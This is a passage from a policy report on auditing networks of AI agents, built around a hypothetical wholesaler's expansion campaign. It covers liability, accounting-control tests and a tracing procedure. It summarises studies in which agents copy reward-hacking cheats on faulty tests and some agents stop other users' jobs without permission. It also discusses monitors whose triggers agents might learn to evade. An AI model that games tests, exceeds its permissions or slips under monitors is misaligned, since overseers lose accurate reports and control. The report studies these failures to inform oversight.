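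Checking a cap requires much less information. The auditor needs to know how much the agents spent, how many tasks they started, and who the firm's affiliates are, and needs a record of who approved each increase and when. Much of this should already be in bank statements and the agents' hosting bills. The owner's plans could stay private, and the auditor would still learn who the controller is, or at least who authorizes the spending.

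A government could ask every firm above a certain level of agent spending for these figures once a year, and send auditors only when something looked odd. Reasons to visit would include a script that renews every budget or a sharp rise in tasks with no recorded human decision behind them. A firm that wanted to hide its agents could leave them out of its return. Comparing returns with hosting companies' customer records would catch some of these firms, but not those that run their agents on their own computers.

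Annual figures can't replace tests of a deployment. The coding teams whose software missed many sepsis patients would have passed any check on the number of tasks or the money spent. The figures also wouldn't show whether a forgotten schedule would restart the wholesaler's agents after a regulator had ordered them to stop. The regulator would do better to use the figures to choose which deployments to test.

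The figures could also distinguish the two wholesalers whose subagents looked identical. In the first month, both firms might report the same spending and the same number of tasks. Once the rival had its forty new customers, its tasks for finding more should fall to almost none. The wholesaler's would stay at 150 a day or rise, and the owner's name would be listed with each increase.

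## What if agents of many organisations work towards one end?

The wholesaler could expand just as fast while reporting far fewer agent tasks if it bought the work from other firms. A research company's agents could find unhappy cafés, an advertising agency's agents could buy the advertisements, and a haulier's agents could plan the deliveries. Each supplier would report its own modest spending on agents. Counting affiliates together would not connect these companies, so an auditor would have to examine the network to see that they are working on one campaign.

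### Networks with and without a controller

The wholesaler's network is directed, because a single controller decides what the suppliers' agents do for the campaign. In an undirected network, the agents' interactions produce a result that nobody is aiming for. Suppose fifty wholesalers each tell an agent to set prices for the highest profit. The agents may all learn that competitors match price cuts but also follow price rises. Cafés would then pay more everywhere, though no owner asked for that. Something similar seems to have happened at German petrol stations. Reid and colleagues cite research in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing software, although the programs could not communicate directly.

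*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an undirected harm in a traffic experiment. Groups of 50 GPT agents received a routing tip. When the researchers added a one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of people who got the same tip and warning stayed fairly evenly spread. No agent needed a traffic jam to reach its goal, so an audit of each agent's goal would have missed the problem.

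The two kinds of network also differ in whether one organisation can end the whole activity. If the wholesaler cancelled its contracts, the campaign would end, although the suppliers would carry on working for other customers. If one of the fifty wholesalers switched off its pricing agent, the other forty-nine would probably keep their prices high. In a directed network, auditors can therefore look for the controller, starting with whoever pays for the work and receives the results. An undirected network has no controller, so someone has to monitor the market, road or other environment that the agents share, or change its rules.

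A directed network of agents is easily mistaken for a group of independent ones. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's experiment on combining safe models as an example of risk from interacting agents. Two models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when they worked separately. But the experiment assumes that an adversary directs both models, so they form a small directed network. Many apparently independent agents can also have few owners. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

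### Who can act in each of the three tiers

The framework by Reid and colleagues ranks three arrangements of agents in tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. It does not cover who holds the aim. The table applies the tiers to audits.

| Who governs the agents | Whom an auditor could examine | Who could order a change | What falls to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation and all its agents | The organisation | Very little |
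| Several organisations under agreed rules | Each member, and whoever runs the shared systems | Each member for its own agents, and the operator for what passes between them | Harm that no member can see in its own records, unless the rules require shared monitoring |
| No common authority | Each organisation separately | Nobody, for the whole | Issuing identities to all agents, and halting a failure that crosses platforms |

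Even inside one organisation, a harm may come from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive. The organisation can still change any of the agents involved. But Reid and colleagues warn that a firm can leave this single-organisation tier without noticing. If cafés start using their own agents to answer the wholesaler's letters, the system then includes agents that the wholesaler does not govern.

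An online marketplace is a typical example of organisations working under agreed rules. Its operator can set quotas, suspend a seller or pause trading. It may need to use these powers because restraint by individual members doesn't last: a firm whose agents limit their use of a shared resource loses out to firms whose agents do not. Members can be relied on even less to prevent collusion, since they profit from it at their customers' expense.

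Mistakes are also harder to undo between organisations. In one of the framework's examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend 20,000 dollars on servers, then lowers the limit to 10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Because the seller is also party to the deal, the buyer can't cancel the purchase alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

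Where there is no common authority, an organisation can restrict its own agents' tools and treat every unfamiliar agent as untrustworthy. It can adopt voluntary standards and deal mainly with others who have done so. Technical standards for agent identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues the identities. No single operator can stop a failure that is spreading across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried. Reid and colleagues describe these gaps for policymakers but do not recommend how to fill them.

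A controller could direct a network in any of the tiers. The wholesaler might use its own agents, hire suppliers under contract, or find strangers' agents on the open internet. Undirected harm can also happen inside a single firm, for example when a team of agents shares a daily computing allowance and uses it up by noon because each agent takes whatever it needs. An auditor therefore has to find out both whether anyone directs the agents and who can change them.

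### Could a group become generally capable?

Most AI safety methods assume a single powerful system. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence may instead appear first in a group of less capable agents. They call this the patchwork hypothesis, and they define artificial general intelligence as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform.

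Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides it up, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue figures, and another writes code to analyse the trend. The group can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone. They expect such groups to spread because most businesses would choose a cheap specialist that is good enough over an expensive model that can do everything, and because shared communication standards let specialists find and hire one another.

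There might be no clear moment at which a patchwork became generally intelligent. Its abilities could build up gradually, or jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator, though it might not need a central orchestrator. It could also include people doing narrow jobs that the agents assign. To detect such a system, Tomašev and colleagues would track tasks that groups of agents can solve but no member can solve alone, and look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

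The hypothesis is plausible but unproven. A group that can write a financial report is still far from one that can do everything people do. Individual agents have also improved quickly since Tomašev and colleagues described most models as limited to software tasks of under three hours, so a single agent may reach that level before a group does.

The hypothesis matters for a rule about bounded goals because it concerns ability, not aims. As with Drexler's services, every agent in a patchwork could have a bounded task, yet anyone able to assign enough of those tasks would have general ability at their disposal.

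### How a controlled market for agents would work

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents from different owners should trade services inside controlled markets. Because any one protection may fail, they want several layers: the market's design, minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation.

The market would have a permeable boundary. Agents would get outside information through approved gateways instead of browsing the web freely, and a person might have to approve a payment or message before it left the market. If the wholesaler's suppliers worked inside such a market, someone could count the letters to cafés at the gate. A sealed market would be safer but of little use to a wholesaler that needs to reach real cafés. Tomašev and colleagues concede that agents could produce more requests than people can check.

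To enter the system, each agent would need a permanent digital identity tied to a verified legal owner, and so would any agent it created. A good record would give an agent access to more important work. Before taking a high-stakes task, an agent might have to pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI reviewer found its conduct malicious or negligent. The system would also have to stop owners from inventing extra agents to praise their own.

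This would help an auditor find out who owns an agent, but someone else may control it. The haulier's agents would carry the haulier's name even while they worked for the wholesaler. To reveal a directed network, the records would also need to name the customer behind each task.

For auditing, the market would keep a log in which each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry would break the chain. Investigators could trace a harmful outcome back through the agents that contributed to it. Automatic monitors would watch for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group's growing share of computing power, and could respond by raising fees, slowing particular agents or pausing the whole market. The exact triggers would stay secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Several independent bodies of trained people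 would have the authority to investigate and intervene.

The market could also charge agents for harm they cause to others. For instance, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee because they make searching slower and less accurate for everyone. Another measure would stop any owner or group from gaining too much power in the market. This comes closest to limiting the wholesaler's expansion, but it would apply to power inside the market, not to the wholesaler's share of café supplies.

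No one has tested the whole design, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of its parts still need development. The case for it rests largely on analogies with company law and with stock exchanges, which pause trading in a crash. The evidence for the problems is better than the evidence for the solutions. In a simulation that Reid and colleagues describe, agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues also report that no reputation system in use can both resist fake identities and correct for language models' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism.

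The layers would protect one another only if they tended to fail for different reasons. That is doubtful where AI systems both do the work and check it. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An AI reviewer could easily make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews.

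### Cheating that spreads without a leader

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how agents respond to one another's work. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests, so an honest agent could only submit code that failed or report the fault.

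When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record, which showed their teammates' code and labelled it accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

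Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each had one planted agent that always cheated, 64 planted honest agents and 191 agents that could do either. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels to show whether it had passed. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

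The planted cheater gave no orders, so this was an undirected network. An auditor looking for a controller would have found one agent that broke a rule and many others that copied it or one another. But the network result is less general than its size suggests, because all of these agents ran on one model and no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions on a second problem. In Vaid's smaller tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

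These results matter for the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, in which automatic checks would release payments. If a check is faulty, other agents could learn from each payment that the cheat is acceptable. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and issuing warnings before it is accepted. Timing made a large difference. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. A log that helps auditors could also spread bad methods if every agent could read it. Tomašev and colleagues would let only approved overseers and monitoring systems see reports of incidents and weaknesses, and Vaid's findings are a reason to restrict records of rejected work in the same way.

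Short tasks may offer some protection. Agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

### When every user has a separate agent

Vaid's agents all had the same kind of task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people and compete for something they share. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested up to five models in each. In every setting, they compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of separate agents, one for each user. In the main version, the team's agents could message one another.

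The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

| What the users shared | Measure of success | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for adding code to a project | Value of completed fixes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

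In the remaining setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In 94% to 99% of the teams' completed orders and bookings, someone had sent the request to the agent that finalised them, but that agent had the message in its context only 47% to 67% of the time. It had often placed the order or booking before reading its messages.

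The causes differed between settings. With the shared computing budget, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, whereas Opus 5 never did. Paliskara and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether permission had been given, and did not check its judgements against people's.

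None of the users wanted the group to do badly, and an auditor could have found every agent bounded and loyal to its user. The remedies mostly changed how the agents worked together. When the ordering platform blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages, agents honoured the request in 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% of those rerun without the change. At the clinic, clearer instructions to every agent raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than the single agent's rate.

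The remedy for the computing budget was a team lead instructed to prioritise the most valuable work. Teams of four and eight with such a lead did better than the single agent. But a lead who directs everyone also turns an undirected network into a directed one. The auditor can then examine the lead, but the lead could also hold an open-ended aim.

### Who is liable when a chain crosses providers?

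Suppose the haulier's agent gives Friday as the deadline, meaning the day the lorry leaves. The advertising agency's agent takes Friday to be the delivery date and promises it to the cafés. Several cafés run out of cups over the weekend, although each agent did its job as it understood it.

Anita Srinivasan argues in an article for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that liability rules assume one identifiable system that a person chose to use. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law doesn't settle how to divide the blame if three companies' agents contributed to the harm.

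Older doctrines are hard to apply to such chains too. Product liability rules for component makers assume that someone chose the components in advance. An orchestrator may choose another company's agent at run time, and a court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer had "assembled" a product from parts it never selected. Employer liability depends on a principal who authorised the work, but perhaps no person chose that combination of agents. A court could hold several companies jointly liable, but to divide the damages it would need to know what each agent contributed, and most systems don't record enough at each hand-off to show this.

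Srinivasan would require a log of every hand-off and a verifiable identity that connects each agent to its developer. Legislators would also have to say how to share liability, for instance by presuming that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it shows otherwise. Better logs would help, but it may still be unclear who was at fault. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which the best AI method identified the agent behind a failure only 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2%, though newer models may do better.

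European law has a similar gap. Nugteren points out that the Commission's draft test for combined systems misses risks that arise between separately controlled agents with no shared high-risk purpose. Each provider analyses the interactions its own system encounters, but there is no mechanism for combining the findings. After a serious incident, providers of general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and the interaction that caused the harm may not appear in any of their reports.

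The cafés are better off than this suggests, because they bought their cups from the wholesaler and can complain to it. The wholesaler can then argue with its suppliers. But liability would limit the campaign's growth no more than it does for a single firm. A presumption against the orchestrator's developer would not change that, because the developer didn't choose the wholesaler's aim.

### Whom could a network audit hold responsible?

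The obvious objection to auditing networks is that nobody has to act on the result. A firm can pay a fine, change its software or lose a licence, but a network has no bank account or directors, and its members can all blame one another.

The objection is fairly simple to answer for a directed network, because the auditor can examine the whole network while the duty to change it falls on the controller. The wholesaler can cancel its contracts or set a limit on the campaign, and the suppliers need only disclose what the wholesaler ordered. Disclosure would still burden a haulier with hundreds of customers, so it would make sense to ask only about customers already under audit.

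Tomašev and colleagues answer the objection by comparing groups of agents with companies. The law already treats a company as a single entity that can be liable for what its employees do together, and they think it could develop something similar for groups of agents. This could work for a group that registers, has an accountable representative and puts up money in advance. Fifty competing wholesalers whose pricing agents happen to push prices up have done none of these things. Treating them as one company would punish some for what others did.

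In an undirected network, it seems better to place duties on whoever runs the shared environment. A marketplace operator can watch for prices that rise together and suspend the agents involved. The ordering platform in the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues improved results without anyone deciding which agent was to blame. Members could have smaller duties, such as keeping logs and reporting incidents. They could also pay into an insurance fund, which Tomašev and colleagues suggest for cases where it is hard to establish who is responsible for a harm.

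The objection is much stronger on the open internet, where there may be no operator to regulate. A government could still require firms within its reach to identify their agents and limit what those agents do. But it could not order the whole network to stop, and an auditor who found harm there might have only the government to report to.

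## How could an auditor find where a deployment ends?

To examine a whole deployment or network, an auditor has to decide which agents, people and firms belong to it. Suppose the wholesaler's owner, who is also its only director, has told an orchestrator to expand the business and now checks the sales figures once a month before renewing the orchestrator's budget. The orchestrator keeps 19 subagents running around the clock, enough for about 150 three-hour tasks a day. The wholesaler also owns a delivery company. Its manager plans the routes, and its customers' fees cover its costs. An outside advertising agency's agent takes jobs from the orchestrator and thirty other clients. All these agents run on one company's AI model, on a cloud host's computers. The model provider and the host each serve thousands of customers.

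The auditor begins with the subagent that buys advertising. All of these parties have some connection with it, so the auditor can't tell from a connection alone which of them belong to the deployment.

### Tasks, money, stopping and memory

The most direct test is who issues the tasks. The orchestrator assigns work to the 19 subagents and the agency's agent, and the director instructs the orchestrator, so all of them belong together. The same 150 tasks that go out every morning also belong together, because one timer issues them all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly defines a "collection" as an agent together with the agents that act under authority derived from it. But a collection extends only downwards from the agent an auditor starts with. The advertising subagent delegates nothing, so its collection contains only itself, and an auditor who stopped there would learn nothing about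 the other 18 subagents.

An auditor could trace whose money pays for the work, since payments often leave better records than task messages do. Invoices would lead the auditor to the agency even if nobody had kept the orchestrator's messages to its agent. But the wholesaler also pays the model provider, the cloud host and the landlord, so this test can include too much. It can also leave out too much, because an agent funded by commission on its own sales needs no budget from the wholesaler, and neither does the delivery company.

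If the rule is meant to preserve people's ability to end the work, who can stop it matters most. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) were terrified of agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to switch them off. But many parties can stop the work without having any say in what it is for. The cloud host could halt all the wholesaler's agents by switching off its servers, but it could do the same to thousands of unrelated businesses. An auditor who grouped everything that one party can stop would have to treat all those businesses' work as a single deployment.

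An auditor can also group agents that read the same files or use one another's results, much as the EU's draft test for combined systems does. This test includes the delivery company, because the orchestrator checks the company's record of late deliveries before choosing which town to enter next. It excludes the cloud host, which stores the files but doesn't use their contents. It misses the timer's agents because they share nothing. It can also group too many agents together, since agents from fifty competing wholesalers may all read the same public price list without working for the same person.

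### Control in the accounting sense

Accountants have long had to decide which companies belong together, because a parent company generally has to publish combined accounts for everything it controls. The international standard for this is IFRS 10, which the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012) brought into EU law. Under IFRS 10, one company controls another only if it has all of the following:

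- power over the other company, meaning existing rights that let it direct the activities that significantly affect that company's returns
- exposure or rights to returns that vary with the other company's performance, such as dividends or losses
- the ability to use its power to affect those returns

The wholesaler controls its delivery company because it can replace the manager, keeps the profits, and could raise them by ordering the manager to drop unprofitable routes. A small shareholder in the delivery company would receive returns but have no power over it. The manager has some power but uses it on someone else's behalf. IFRS 10 calls such a person an agent, meaning a representative, and treats the power as belonging to whoever they represent. If a single party can dismiss the manager without giving a reason, that alone makes the manager a representative.

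Several details of the standard apply well to AI. Power counts even if nobody has used it, so an owner who never checks on the orchestrator still has power over it. One of the standard's examples is a company that only collects debts. Collection is routine while debtors pay on time, so whoever would decide what to do about a default has power over the company, even if nobody has defaulted yet. By the same reasoning, whoever can change a timer has power over it.

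Some rights protect a party's interests without giving it power to run a business. A lender's right to seize a borrower's assets after missed payments is a "protective right" of this kind. A supplier's dependence on its main customer also doesn't by itself give that customer control. But a right to approve or block ordinary business decisions can prevent anyone else from having control, even if its holder can't propose any.

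The IASB (2022), which sets the standard, reviewed it and found that it was working as intended, without unexpected costs. But the standard is meant to establish whose profits and debts to combine, and an AI orchestrator has no profits. Even if the orchestrator chose every task for years, the accounting test would still identify a person or a company instead. That helps an auditor find out who benefits from the work, but not who or what is choosing it.

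### How Enron kept debt off its accounts

The American energy company Enron showed how a firm can exploit a badly drawn boundary. Enron did business with special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for a narrow purpose, such as holding one investment. Under the American rules of the time, Enron could leave such an entity's debts out of its own accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity and invested an amount equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets, with that money at risk throughout.

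The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-773* includes the findings of William Powers, who led an investigation for Enron's board. One case concerned JEDI, a $500 million investment partnership. Enron kept JEDI's debt off its balance sheet because it shared control with a California pension fund. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out the pension fund, so it had to find a new independent partner or put the debt on its balance sheet. With Enron's help, an Enron employee, Michael Kopper, formed a partnership called Chewco to buy the pension fund's share. Enron and Kopper couldn't find an outside investor to put up the 3% needed to keep Chewco off Enron's books, so they financed the purchase almost entirely with debt. Enron left both Chewco and JEDI out of its accounts anyway.

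In November 2001, Enron announced that it would put both back into its accounts, retroactively to 1997. Together with a correction for another partnership, this added 711 million dollars to its reported debt for 1997 and cut its 1999 profit of 893 million dollars by 248 million. Enron filed for bankruptcy within a month. The total gap between its reported and real debt was far larger. According to Mondaq, a legal publisher, Enron reported about 13 billion dollars of debt in its accounts for the third quarter of 2001 and told its bankers the same day that the real figure was about 38 billion.

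Enron broke the rules, but Powers pointed out that it could have lawfully kept such debt off its balance sheet by structuring the deals correctly. The rules also had a gap. According to a lawyer's interview in projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing*, the traditional test was who held a majority of the votes, so an entity with no majority holder appeared in nobody's combined accounts.

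America's accounting standard-setter responded with Interpretation 46, issued in January 2003 and revised that December. According to the Journal of Accountancy, if an entity lacks enough investment at risk to finance its own activities, the entity's "primary beneficiary" must include it in the beneficiary's accounts. In CFO magazine's summary, the primary beneficiary is whoever stands to gain or lose the most. Under IFRS 10, a separate standard, a large share of the gains suggests control but doesn't prove it.

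The 3% rule shows why an auditor of agents should be wary of fixed thresholds. If a regulator excluded any contractor that got at least 3% of its income from other customers, the wholesaler could get around this by setting up its own advertising agency and finding it one small client. The Chewco case is also a reason to map people as well as companies. Kopper reported to Enron's chief financial officer, and the ownership papers alone might not have revealed that link.

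### What can an agent know about the purpose of its task?

An agent often can't know what its work is for, so an auditor can't rely on asking it, even though that would be easier than tracing money and power. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposed framework for handing tasks between people and AI agents, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that a harmful purpose often becomes visible only when someone combines the results. A person with an illegal aim can deliberately split it into harmless-looking pieces. The wholesaler's aim is legal, but it is just as hard to see from a single task, because the agency's agent receives an order for a week of advertising in one town, much like the orders it gets from thirty other clients.

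Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically. They argue that for current AI systems, the zone includes nearly any request that doesn't break a safety rule. When a request passes through several agents, each may simply forward it. They propose training agents to question requests that are technically safe but ambiguous in context. That could catch some disguised crimes, but agents would probably still forward a request for a week of advertising, because it isn't ambiguous.

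The party that hands out a task may know just as little about who carries it out. If the agency's agent passes the design work to a freelancer's agent, the agency may not want its client, the wholesaler, to know who the freelancer is. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each party should monitor its own supplier and send a signed summary up the chain. The wholesaler would then check how well the agency monitors the freelancer.

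Requiring every task to state its purpose would help only a little, because a controller could state any purpose. Tomašev and colleagues include clarity of intent in their definition of good delegation, but their list of what a task specification must define covers roles, resource limits, progress reports and certifications, not the purpose. Their proposal for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom would be more useful to an auditor, because it doesn't depend on anyone being honest about their aims.

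### Following the arrows

The procedure below combines the five tests. It is original to this report, and nobody has tried it on a real firm.

1. Draw a point for each person, agent, firm and account connected with the audited agent.
2. Draw an arrow from one point to another for each power to issue tasks, provide money or stop the work.
3. Mark an arrow as *directing* if its holder can use the power to choose what work comes next, or to approve or refuse it in the ordinary course of business.
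4. From the audited agent, follow the directing arrows backwards until you reach someone whom nobody else directs. That person or firm is the source, and there may be more than one.
5. From each source, follow the directing arrows forwards to everything they reach. Don't turn backwards again on the way.
6. Write down the date, and repeat the exercise when a directing arrow appears, disappears or changes hands.

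The auditor follows only directing arrows and lists the party behind any other arrow as a supplier or funder, outside the boundary. The cloud host can cut off a customer who doesn't pay or who breaks its terms, but it can't tell the advertising subagent to try another town. Its power resembles a lender's protective right. The rule doesn't depend on how many customers a supplier has, since a firm could manipulate that number. If the host began approving the wholesaler's weekly plans, its arrow would become directing, however many other businesses it served.

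The same rule applies to funding. Cafés fund the wholesaler by buying cups, but their arrows aren't directing because they don't choose its agents' tasks. A bank that can only seize stock after a missed payment doesn't have a directing arrow either. A bank that must approve the orchestrator's budget every month does, and the auditor should follow that arrow.

The model provider and the host still need to appear on the map. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses the word "substrate" for the technical parts a system depends on, including its model, tools, safety filters and hosting. Systems that share a substrate also share its failures. An auditor of reliability might therefore want to examine two unrelated firms together because one faulty model could disrupt both, even though the firms don't share an aim.

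The ban on turning back in step 5 keeps out the agency's other clients. Without it, the auditor could go from the wholesaler to the agency's agent, back to the thirty other clients, and forward to all of their agents. A few more contractors would then connect most businesses in the region.

The auditor should base the arrows on what each party can do in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends inspecting the authority of a running agent, including what it can do through other services or by creating new credentials, instead of relying on the architecture diagram. For example, an orchestrator that can open accounts may be able to direct agents in ways the diagram doesn't show. Contracts can be misleading too. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that a firm can remain formally accountable for a service after another party's orchestrator has gained control over when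 and how to use it. The agency may be answerable for its agent's work, but the wholesaler's orchestrator assigns the tasks for this campaign, so the arrow starts at the orchestrator.

Finding where a deployment ends requires records that connect each task to whoever issued it, with identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical agents. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on information missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied. If a payment log has no field for who ordered each payment, an auditor can't learn that from the log, however many payments it lists. Many firms would probably struggle even to trace an agent's actions back to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions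 to a human sponsor in all their computing environments. The trail may also end at an account whose owner is hiding.

### The wholesaler's map

The advertising subagent gets its tasks from the orchestrator and its money from the wholesaler's account. The orchestrator works under the director's standing instruction, and the director also controls the account. As the owner, the director answers to nobody else at the firm, so the backward trace ends there. If the director were a manager whom an outside owner could dismiss at will, the auditor would have to continue the trace to that owner.

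An auditor who follows the arrows forwards from the director reaches the orchestrator and, through it, all 19 subagents and the agency's agent. Another arrow leads from the director to the delivery company, because the director can replace its manager or change its plans. The model provider and the host have arrows to every agent because they can cut off service, but none of these arrows represents directing.

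| Party | Who issues tasks | Whose money pays | Who can stop the work | Shared memory or results | Accounting control | Tracing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | In | In | In | In | In | In, as the source |
| Orchestrator | In | In | In | In | In | In |
| 19 subagents | In | In | In | In | In | In |
| Delivery subsidiary | Out | Out | In | In | In | In |
| Agency's agent | In | In | In | In | Out | In, for the wholesaler's tasks only |
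| Model provider | Out | In | In | Out | Out | Out, listed as a supplier |
| Cloud host | Out | In | In | Out | Out | Out, listed as a supplier |

The tests give the same result for the director, the orchestrator and the subagents. IFRS 10 deals with companies, not people or software, but its reasoning fits the director, who has the power and keeps the profits. The agents that the wholesaler runs itself are part of its business.

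The tests give different results for the delivery company because some depend on what happens now and others on what could happen. Its manager currently plans the routes and its customers pay its bills, so the task and money tests exclude it. But the director could order it to run the expansion campaign tomorrow. If the boundary excluded the company, the director could move the orchestrator there the day after the audit. If the boundary includes it, the auditor may only need to confirm that the company has no agents working on the campaign, and to check again later.

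The agency's agent is part of the deployment under every test except accounting control. A contract to buy advertising doesn't give the wholesaler power over the agency, even if the agency would struggle without the wholesaler's business. This makes sense for accounts, since the agency's debts aren't the wholesaler's, but it would leave a serious gap in a rule about agents. If the wholesaler replaced all 19 subagents with contractors' agents, an auditor who relied on accounting control would find an orchestrator with no subagents.

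The boundary also has to include the agency's work for the wholesaler but exclude its agent's work for other clients, such as a dentist. This is easiest if the agency keeps a separate agent, account and set of files for each client. Similarly, IFRS 10 lets accountants combine just one part of a company with another company's accounts if none of that part's assets or debts mix with the rest. They call such a part a "silo". If the agency's agent uses one shared memory for all its clients, the auditor will have to separate the work task by task, and may not fully succeed.

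Because the money and stop tests treat all payments and all off switches alike, they count the model provider and the host as part of the deployment.

### When the boundary won't stay fixed

Some deployments change faster than an auditor can map them. Tomašev and colleagues imagine markets in which agents bid for tasks, and their sample bid offers to do a job in 300 seconds. If the wholesaler's orchestrator hired such an agent for each of its 150 daily tasks, one at a time, the agents would work for a total of 750 minutes a day. An auditor who looked at a random moment would find one hired agent 52% of the time and none otherwise. Over a week the orchestrator would make 1,050 hires, perhaps from hundreds of firms.

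The auditor could define the deployment by its source and a period, such as everything this director directed in March, because a list of members is of little use here. Accountants similarly include a subsidiary's results only from the day the parent gains control until the day it loses control. The hired agents may no longer exist when the auditor arrives, but their records can. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an early draft for the body that sets internet standards, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) expect such records to long outlive the agents that produced them. They also treat a subagent as a position in a chain, not a kind of agent. The same agent could work under the wholesaler's orchestrator for five minutes and then hire its own subagents for a rival.

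A hired agent can also hire others, and the trail may become too long for anyone to follow. Tomašev and colleagues suggest contractual breaks in the chain, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or halt and ask a person for new authority. Halting would be more useful to an auditor, because it would leave a record that a person had decided to continue. If the agent accepted liability instead, the auditor would know who pays for a mistake but not who wanted the work.

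An event can also transfer control. Suppose the wholesaler's loan agreement lets the bank take over the orchestrator's instructions after three missed payments. The director is the source until the third missed payment, when the bank may become the source even though no agent, account or contract has changed. A map that the auditor drew in January could be wrong by April, so the auditor should note any event that would move an arrow. A fall in sales would matter only if it led to missed payments.

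Two controllers may also share one orchestrator. Suppose the wholesaler's owner and a coffee roaster each pay half its costs. If each sends its own tasks and the orchestrator keeps their files separate, the auditor can trace each task to one of them and identify two deployments that share the orchestrator. But the orchestrator might use the wholesaler's list of unhappy cafés to sell the roaster's beans. The two campaigns would then build on each other's results, and an auditor who examined only one would miss part of how it grows.

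If the orchestrator can act only when both owners agree, the accounting rules are a poor guide. Under IFRS 10, when two investors must act together to direct a company, neither controls it, so neither combines its accounts with the company's in full. Enron kept JEDI's debt off its balance sheet in broadly this way while it shared control with the pension fund. An auditor who applied this rule to agents would leave the shared orchestrator out of both firms' audits. It would be safer to include it in both and note the overlap, so that anyone adding up the two firms' tasks counts the shared ones only once.

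The owners might instead divide the decisions, with the wholesaler choosing the towns and the roaster setting the prices. Under IFRS 10, only one investor can control a company, so an accountant would have to identify the owner whose decisions affect the returns most. The auditor doesn't have to choose between them and can examine each owner's aim separately. If the roaster wants forty new cafés and the wholesaler wants as many as possible, the orchestrator will still have work to do after the roaster is satisfied.

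## What if the controller is hidden or abroad?

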